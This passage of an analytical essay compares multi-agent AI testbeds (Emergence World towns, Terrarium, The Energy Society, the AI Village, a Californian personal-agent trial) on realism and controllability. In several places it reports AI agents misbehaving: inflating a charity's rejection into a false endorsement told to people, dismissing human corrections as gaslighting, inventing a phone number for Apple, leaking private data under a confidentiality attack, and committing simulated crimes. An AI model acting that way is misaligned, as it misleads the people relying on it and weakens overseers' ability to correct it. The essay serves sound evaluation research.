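| The two counts treat fires differently | The paper gives Flora 28 fires in one place and 56 in another | Another 28 fires would bring the total only to 265 |

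The two totals seem more likely to differ because of counting rules than because they come from different runs. But neither the paper nor the post reconciles them, so these sources don't establish the cause.

The gap affects two of the study's conclusions. The first is that Flora and Mira committed 91% of the mixed town's violations. If the true total is 352, their share could be anything from 61% to 94%, depending on who committed the other 115 violations. The second is that agents' conduct depends on their neighbours. According to the paper, Gemini agents had a slightly lower violation rate in the mixed town (4.2%) than in their own (5.3%). If they committed all of the other 115 violations, their rate in the mixed town would be about 6.4%, higher than in their own. This is the extreme case, but a comparison between towns is fair only if violations are counted the same way in both.

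More errors can enter as a story passes from one summary to the next. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes a summary in which Claude and Gemini "maintained order", but the Gemini town had 683 crimes. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as its official view. Still, someone who read only that page would be misled about one of the five towns.

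### Who is able to check

Anyone with the complete log of tool calls could probably settle the crime count in an afternoon. The paper announces the release of the prompts, settings and logs of the representative runs, including the raw tool calls behind its tables, but a copy of the project's repository from June 2026 still lists the tool-call data as "coming soon". The repository lists documents about the platform but no code for the simulation itself, so outsiders who had only the logs could recount the crimes but could not run a sixth town.

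The licence also limits who can scrutinise the study. It allows non-commercial research and education, but forbids anyone to train, fine-tune, evaluate or benchmark models with the material for commercial purposes. A company that wanted to find out why its own model burned down a library in the simulation would probably need permission, even though it may be in the best position to investigate. Because all four models in the study are closed, Akkil and colleagues could not release the models themselves or any undisclosed changes that the models' developers make to requests.

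Some projects have staff review each request for access by hand. AI Digest does this for its *AI Village dataset*, which comes from an ongoing experiment with AI agents. Users must agree not to train AI systems on the data without written permission and not to identify the people in it. Such restrictions are reasonable when records contain information about real people, but reviewing each request also lets the owner turn down a critic. An independent panel that decided on requests would reduce that risk.

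Researchers have good reason not to put everything online, because companies train language models on text from the internet, and a published world can end up in the training data of the next generation of agents. A model trained on TerraLingua's "freedom manifesto" might write another one in a later run, and researchers could mistake it for a new social development. A model trained on descriptions of Emergence World might recognise ComputeCredits, infer that crimes were being counted and behave better than it would in real use.

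Researchers can put a *canary*, a unique string of characters, in every file they release. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and anyone can later test whether a model can complete the string. Filtering depends on the developers' cooperation, and press reports that quote the files won't contain the string. It might be better to publish the records of finished runs in full but keep some unused worlds private for future tests, and let outside auditors inspect the private worlds under an agreement.

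Outside auditors are especially important because developers often study their own platforms. Emergence AI, which Angelo describes as an enterprise AI startup, built the town, chose the measures and selected the runs to report. Akkil and colleagues also decided which town counted as "collapse" and which as "stable deliberative governance". They plan to have Gemini 2.5 Flash assign these labels and to report how well it agrees with them, but agreement with the platform's developers is a weak test of whether the labels are right. To their credit, they published an audit that complicates the simple account of a peaceful Claude town and reveals faults in their own observer.

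An outside team could label the towns using logs with the model names removed. The team would sometimes guess the model from the writing style, but it would have no platform to promote. It should also receive the runs that the company did not choose as representative.

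## Realism against controllability

Even if an outside audit establishes that a simulated town's records are accurate, agents working for a bank or a hospital may not behave as the town's agents did. Whether they do depends partly on how closely the town resembles the places where companies use agents. But researchers often make a simulated world less realistic on purpose, because it is easier to tell what caused a result in a simpler one.

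*Realism* is how closely the conditions in a simulation resemble those that deployed agents face. *Controllability* is the experimenter's ability to hold constant every factor except the one under study. *External validity* is how well a finding from the simulation holds for deployed agents.

Researchers have to judge external validity for each finding, because a simulated world's realism alone doesn't establish it. A five-minute scheduling test might correctly predict that office agents double-book less often when they share a message board. A simulated town with live news and 15 days of history might still mislead researchers about theft, because its agents can starve and agents working for companies usually don't face that threat.

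### Realism has several parts

A simulation can use the newest model for a five-minute puzzle or run an old model for a year, so calling one simulated world more realistic than another makes little sense without saying in which respect.

| Part of realism | Less realistic | More realistic | What becomes harder to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A small open model | The model that companies deploy | The provider may change or withdraw it |
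| Tools | A few simulated actions | Email, a web browser, payments | Outside services change from day to day |
| Duration | One round | Months | Runs diverge, and each repeat costs more |
| Stakes | Points | People's time or money | People don't respond the same way twice |
| Mix of agents | Copies of one agent | Many models with different owners | Any event has more possible causes |

### A schedule with a known best answer

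Terrarium, the security testbed that Nakamura and colleagues published in October 2025, trades much of this realism for a score readers can check. Its agents communicate through *blackboards*, shared logs they can read and add to. The idea comes from Hearsay-II, an early speech-recognition program. Terrarium's software determines which agents have access to each board, so researchers know which agents could have shared information with each other.

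Each agent has private preferences, which the others learn only if it posts them. The agents discuss their plans and then make their choices. The software calculates a local score for each agent and adds these up to get the joint score.

In the full meeting task, ten agents arrange 15 meetings. To see how the scoring works on a smaller scale, suppose three agents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have to arrange three video meetings at 9, 10 or 11 o'clock. Ana organises a meeting with Ben, Ben one with Chloe, and Chloe one with Ana. Ana prefers 9 and 10, Ben 10 and 11, and Chloe 9 and 11.

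In this simplified version, an agent scores one point for each of its two meetings that is at a time it prefers, and one for each that it can attend without a clash. The real task also takes travel time and priorities into account. The joint score is

*F* = *F*(Ana) + *F*(Ben) + *F*(Chloe),

and the most it can be is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Only one schedule achieves this: Ana meets Ben at 10, Ben meets Chloe at 11, and Chloe meets Ana at 9. No agent could work this out from its own preferences, but any of them could once all three had posted theirs.

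Now suppose Chloe ignores the board and puts its meeting with Ana at 10, when Ana is already meeting Ben.

| Agent | Score with the best schedule | Score after Chloe's choice | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | Two meetings clash, so it misses one |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | None |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | It doesn't like 10 o'clock |
| Total | 12 | 10 | |

Nakamura and colleagues convert each total to a scale on which the worst possible schedule scores 0 and the best scores 100. The worst total here is 7, which comes from holding all three meetings at the same time. Chloe's schedule therefore scores (10 − 7)/(12 − 7), or 60 out of 100. One uncooperative choice lowered the score by 40 points, although it lowered the raw total by only a sixth.

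### Three tasks and a claim about one bad agent

The framework's other two tasks work in a similar way. In one, eight homes schedule their appliances over 24 time slots so that the neighbourhood draws as little power as possible from the main grid. In the other, six agents choose outfits for users who have favourite colours and friends they want to match or avoid matching. Nakamura and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on each task with the same 30 seeds.

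| Model | Meetings | Smart homes | Outfits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.1 ± 8.1 | 66.2 ± 22.4 | 58.0 ± 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.8 ± 9.0 | 65.4 ± 38.4 | 61.0 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 72.8 ± 12.6 | 77.4 ± 38.4 | 58.0 ± 13.0 |

Surprisingly, the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, did best on smart homes, probably because Nakamura and colleagues left out runs in which the agents failed to make all their choices. This happened often with GPT-4.1-nano, so its score of 77.4 describes only the runs it completed, which may have been easier.

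They then tested attacks on confidentiality, availability and integrity, using GPT-4.1-mini and the meeting task. In the confidentiality test, an agent gave away private information despite an instruction not to. The attack on availability caused an error in all 30 runs.

The integrity results are less clear. Nakamura and colleagues write that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, but the joint score was 81.7 with such an agent and 81.8 without one. They acknowledge elsewhere that the drop is not significant. The scale runs from the worst possible schedule to the best, so the loss was a thousandth of the possible range. In a simulated town with no such scale, a few alarming messages from the adversarial agent might have been mistaken for a system failure.

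The result doesn't prove that one bad agent is harmless either. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 30 runs, and one treats the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(9.0²/30 + 9.6²/30) ≈ 2.4 points.

The data would then be compatible with a true loss of almost 5 points. Both sets used the same seeds, so comparing the runs seed by seed would probably narrow this range. A joint score can also miss a harm that moves points from one agent to another. If Chloe gained a point by deceiving Ana out of one, the total would stay the same.

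The trade-off for this clarity is that the agents have almost no history. According to UMass AISec's *Terrarium Framework Documentation*, each run of the three tasks has only one iteration, so agents can't retaliate in a later round and norms can't develop. Their prompts also tell them to cooperate, so their cooperation can't count as emergent. The documentation describes an additional trading game in which agents negotiate, which gives them more room to pursue their own interests. It also recommends GPT-4.1 models over GPT-5, which it describes as too slow for tasks that use many tools, so convenience can keep even a well-controlled testbed on older models.

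### The Energy Society

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) simulates a small economy in which agents have more of a history, but researchers can still change one feature at a time. Five agents, each using a different open model, take part for up to 30 rounds. They spend energy on every token they generate and earn it by answering multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. An agent with no energy shuts down, and only a donation can revive it.

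A call to a model costs

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the size of the model in billions of parameters. For 2,000 tokens, a model of size 4 pays 60 units and a model of size 9 pays 90. Thinking for longer may help an agent answer correctly, but it also brings the agent closer to shutting down.

Hansen and colleagues compared a baseline with five variants, which either charged all models the same price per token, removed discussion between agents, removed memory, halved the number of jobs, or let agents cheaply sabotage a job. They told agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's. They ran each combination with five seeds, for a total of 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 runs.

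In the competitive baseline, no agent donated anything. The three smaller models survived all 30 rounds, while the two larger ones averaged only 14.0 and 5.2 active rounds. When the goal was changed to the group's energy, these averages rose to 19.2 and 10.4, largely because the smaller models revived the larger ones. One small model spent 29% of its actions on donations and shut down in two of its five runs. Changing one sentence about the goal produced this self-sacrifice, so it is good evidence that the agents follow their stated goal, but weaker evidence that they are generous by nature. The agents rarely used sabotage. One agent chose it four times in total, always under the competitive goal.

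The larger models were less efficient even when all models paid the same price per token. With only five models, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between them. The best comparison is between two models from the same family, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. At equal prices and under the competitive goal, the 4B model earned 2.76 units for each unit spent, and the 9B model earned 1.51.

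### What happens when one feature is removed

The Energy Society also tests how well researchers can isolate a cause. When Hansen and colleagues removed discussion, agents more often chose the same job and had to split the reward. Under the competitive goal, these collisions rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run. The researchers conclude that discussion is vital to coordination.

But discussion also uses energy. Without discussion, the larger models survived longer, so more agents were competing for the same 12 jobs. The published activity rates imply that the number of agent pairs that could collide rose by roughly 60%, while collisions rose by 64%. Under the cooperative goal, possible pairs roughly doubled and collisions rose about two and a half times. Much of the increase in collisions may therefore have come from more agents being active. A cleaner test would deduct the energy for discussion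 as usual but hide the recommendations from the agents.

Removing memory raised the share of hard jobs that agents attempted from 38.1% to 56.6% under the competitive goal, and from 36.1% to 58.3% under the cooperative one. The change was large and nearly the same under both goals, so agents probably use past failures to judge which jobs to avoid.

Hansen and colleagues are right to present their results as possible dynamics. They point out that five seeds are few and that different wording could change the agents' behaviour. The largest model in the study has about nine billion parameters and is far less capable than the best models companies deploy. None of the agents' decisions affects anyone outside the simulation.

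### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, gives up most of this control. Its agents use models from several companies, and each has its own computer. They share a group chat and can send email and use the web. Every one to three weeks they get a new goal, such as raising money for charity. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, compares it to a field site. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), AI Digest's co-founder Adam Binksmith similarly describes it as an ecosystem that an anthropologist can study.

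One project in the Village shows what contact with outsiders can add. The agents built a website to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that their tool was useful and saved a note in their memory to mention it in future messages. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

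The designers of a closed world would have had to think of a charity that sends ambiguous rejections and write its replies, which they might have made too clear to misread. Nobody had to plan this in the Village, but the false claim reached people who might have acted on it.

The records don't show why the claim grew. Agents in the Village summarise their memory after every 40 actions, and a summary can turn a polite refusal into an endorsement. Agents also tend to accept what their peers repeat. The goal of persuading charities may have encouraged exaggeration too, or one model may have been unusually prone to it. Kozobarich argues reasonably that memory and group agreement reinforce each other, but the Village never ran the same campaign with either one removed.

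Researchers could test this in a closed world by giving new agents the same rejection, with either full records or summaries, and having them work either alone or in groups. Twenty runs of each of the four combinations would show which factor matters more.

Comparisons over time are no easier. The Village grew from four agents running for two hours a day to 27 running for eight, or from 8 to 216 agent-hours a day. False claims would therefore become 27 times as frequent even if each agent were as honest as before. The models and goals also changed over the same period.

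Human corrections were also less effective than one might expect. When people told the agents that a document they had spent a day searching for didn't exist, the agents interpreted this as gaslighting and treated their search logs as evidence that the document was real. This failure is worrying for anyone planning to supervise agents by correcting them, though one episode can't show how common it is.

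### Personal agents in California

The agents in the Californian community of 239 acted for real people. The trial was part of Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Healdsburg that ran from 30 May to 27 June 2026. The organisers (Edge Esmeralda, 2026) expected more than 500 people from fields such as technology, science and art, with about 150 there at any time. They planned to offer each of them a personal agent.

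According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, a matching service picked the 572 recommendations from 9,688 possible connections. In 147 cases both people accepted and began chatting, which does not mean they met in person. The institute has some interest in the trial's success because it was a partner, as it announced in *Coasean bargaining in the real world*.

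A group of 239 people contains 28,441 possible pairs. If each possible connection was a different pair, the service found a reason to introduce about a third of them. Choosing which 572 to recommend was harder, and residents accepted about 26% of the recommendations.

No closed simulation could have produced that 26% acceptance rate, because it depended on what real people wanted. But it isn't clear how much of it was due to the agents' matching. The residents had chosen to spend up to four weeks among people with similar interests, and many might have accepted almost any introduction. The organisers could have tested this by including some random introductions without revealing which they were. If residents had accepted a quarter of those as well, the matching would not have raised the rate.

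The agents also recommended how to spend a shared fund, with proposals ranging from filament for 3D printers to a strange bucket hat. nsnodes' *digest 25* puts the fund at $10,000, or about $42 for each of the 239 participants. The stakes are real but too small to show how agents would handle a company's budget.

It is also unclear how much owners influence their agents. 虎嗅网 reports that an agent called PoolParty wanted to package and sell the forum's discussions, and that other agents objected. The objections may have come from the models' training, the owners' instructions, or what the agents had read on the forum. A simulation could give every agent the same instructions, but it would then lose the variety of owners that made the trial realistic.

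### The case for open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that researchers should study agents in such settings more often. It defines *open-world evaluations* as long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers assess by closely reading a small number of runs. The AI Village is one of its examples, and one of the paper's authors works at AI Digest.

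Evaluations can be classified along five dimensions: how open the setting is, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether people may step in, and whether the assessment relies mainly on reading logs. No single dimension is decisive, so an evaluation can count as open-world even if it takes place in a sandbox.

In the first experiment, one agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and took it through Apple's review process. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent needed help five times, but only once through its own fault, when it lost track of where some credentials were. The logs also showed that it had given Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for one, which a simple record of success or failure would not have shown.

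This experiment had only one agent, so it isn't evidence about societies, but the argument for running it applies to them too. Real institutions have forms, delays and rules that a simulation's designers may leave out, and agents may respond to these in ways nobody predicted.

Open-world evaluations work best for questions about what agents can do. One approved app is enough to show that an agent can get an app approved, but it is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that these evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. They told the agent that they were evaluating it, because they consider evaluation awareness a problem mainly for tests of alignment.

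Many questions about social behaviour are of the less suitable kind. Knowing that agents can turn a rejection into an endorsement is useful, but a charity deciding whether to trust them needs to know how often they do so. The phone number raises a similar question. Sending hundreds of test apps to Apple would burden its reviewers, but sending them to a closed imitation of its forms would not. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. With an imitation that replied immediately, the same money would pay for about 40 runs.

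### Five requirements that conflict

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, has published a description of the testbeds it would like to support. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* lists five requirements:

- scalable, with a realistic number of agents and a suitable variety of tools and knowledge
- high-fidelity, capturing how the most advanced agents behave
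- externally valid, so that researchers know under which conditions to trust the results
- safe and secure, so that dangerous group behaviour stays contained
- reproducible, so that researchers can compare methods

Several pairs of these conflict.

| Pair | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|
| Scalable and high-fidelity | Advanced models cost more to run, so the same budget pays for fewer agents |
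| Scalable and safe | More agents produce more messages and actions than people can watch |
| Scalable and reproducible | Large runs are expensive to repeat |
| High-fidelity and safe | More capable agents may find gaps that weaker ones miss |
| High-fidelity and reproducible | Companies update and withdraw their most advanced models |
| Externally valid and safe | Checking results against real use may expose people to the behaviour under study |
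| Externally valid and reproducible | Real deployments change, so a check made this year may not hold next year |

The agents in the Californian trial processed 17.5 billion tokens in four weeks. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a simulation on that scale would cost $17,500 per run. Testing a single feature with ten runs that include it and ten that don't would cost $350,000.

Some of these goals are compatible, since a closed world with recorded inputs is both safer and easier to repeat. Fidelity usually helps external validity, but the two are distinct. The foundation defines external validity as knowing when to trust a conclusion and when not to. A crude simulation could meet this standard if researchers knew exactly where its results stopped holding, and a very realistic one could fail it if nobody had checked.

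### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

One view is that realism and controllability inherently conflict, because an experimenter controls a world by deciding what can happen in it, and real deployments contain events that nobody decided on. Kapoor and colleagues accept poorer reproducibility because they think standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic.

This view is right about real people and live services, but less convincing about other parts of realism. Replacing the model in Terrarium with a newer one would make the test more realistic without giving agents any new way to behave unpredictably outside it. A longer run costs more, but the experimenter can still fix its rules and starting state, and can keep the mix in a mixed population the same every time. In these cases researchers are often short of money or computing time, and cheaper models would help.

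The opposing view is that careful design can provide enough of both. Its supporters can point to four remedies, which work to different degrees.

The simplest approach is to switch features on one at a time. The Energy Society shows that this can produce clear results, as with memory, but also that removing one feature can change several things. This approach also misses effects that depend on a combination of features, as when discussion might help only agents that have memory. Testing every combination of the five changes in the Energy Society, under both goals and with five seeds each, would take 2⁵ × 2 × 5 = 320 runs instead of 60. A sensible compromise is to test the few combinations that seem most likely to matter.

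Recorded data works well for events that don't depend on the agents, such as weather, but much less well for people. Suppose researchers replay the Californian trial with a new matching agent. They know how residents responded to the 572 recommendations they received, but not how they would have responded to the other 9,116 possible connections, some of which the new agent might recommend. The 572 weren't a random sample, so the researchers can't assume that residents would have accepted 26% of the rest. A language model could play the missing residents, but then the result would depend partly on how that model simulates people's preferences.

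The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using *distilled* models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one. This would make large societies affordable, provided the small model behaves like the large one in a group as well as alone. Researchers cannot assume this of an ordinary small model. In the cooperative baseline of the Energy Society, donations made up 29%, 3% and 9% of the actions of three models of about the same size. Similar average scores do not establish that two models behave alike either. GPT-4.1-mini came within 1.3 points of GPT-4.1 on Terrarium's meetings, but the two might still respond quite differently to a dishonest colleague. Before substituting a small model for a large one, researchers should check that changing a rule affects both similarly, as they should when substituting an open model for a closed one.

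Comparing predictions with real deployments is the most direct test of external validity. Deployment data can also improve the prediction itself. Suppose a simulation finds that a shared message board cuts duplicated work by 30 percentage points among agents with long memories and by 10 among agents with short ones. If half the simulated agents have long memories, the average effect is 20 points. If only a tenth of a company's agents do, the better prediction is

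0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 points.

This calculation needs a controlled experiment to measure the two effects separately, and real data on how common each kind of agent is. It fails if the company's agents differ in another important way that the simulation left out.

Researchers need to write down their prediction before they see the deployment data, since almost any simulation resembles real life in some respect. For dangerous behaviour, comparing the prediction with deployment data may come too late to prevent the first harm. If a company fixes the problem because of the prediction, the prediction will look wrong even though it was useful. Small supervised trials reduce the risk of finding out too late but, like the fund in California, they often have lower stakes than the use they are supposed to represent.

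### From virtual towns to workplaces

Emergence AI wants businesses to learn from its virtual towns about the agents they use. In Shaastra's feature, its co-founder Ravi Kokku asks how a company would notice, six months from now, that its agents were drifting from their goals. His colleague Prasenjit Dey expects businesses to combine agents from different makers, some less well tested than others, and worries that these agents might collude. Both concerns are reasonable, but it is less clear that the towns measure drift or collusion.

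Deepak Akkil, who built the towns, says that an agent which receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. A shared cause could also produce this pattern. A celebration would lead to many hugs in a short time even if no agent influenced another, and a shortage of credits could likewise lead to many thefts. The towns are controllable enough for researchers to settle the question by having the software make one agent hug another at random moments, then comparing the following hour with hours that had no such hug.

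Even if one hug does lead to another in a simulation, it is uncertain whether agents in a workplace would behave the same way. A company's agents have different tasks and permissions, usually have human supervisors, and don't need to steal credits to survive. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that existing work in stylised games and simulated social environments has "important limitations", and it is asking for testbeds with more realistic tools, memory and economic constraints. Hansen and colleagues warn against using their survival economy as a guide to designing or deploying real systems. 虎嗅网 concludes that simulated societies are most useful for finding behaviours that might occur, which researchers can then check through repeated experiments and real data.

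A finding that recurs in very different worlds is more likely to hold elsewhere than one that depends on a single town's rules. The spread of false records may be such a finding. In TerraLingua, agents starved because they trusted false warnings about food. In Emergence World, agents prepared for a newcomer that the town hall had wrongly listed as created, and in the AI Village they searched for a document that didn't exist. These worlds had different models, tools and stakes, so a particular model, tool or set of stakes is unlikely to explain all three cases. But people noticed these cases because they were striking, and nobody has counted how often agents in the same worlds caught a false record and corrected it. A company can reasonably plan for the problem, but it can't estimate how often it will occur without that count.
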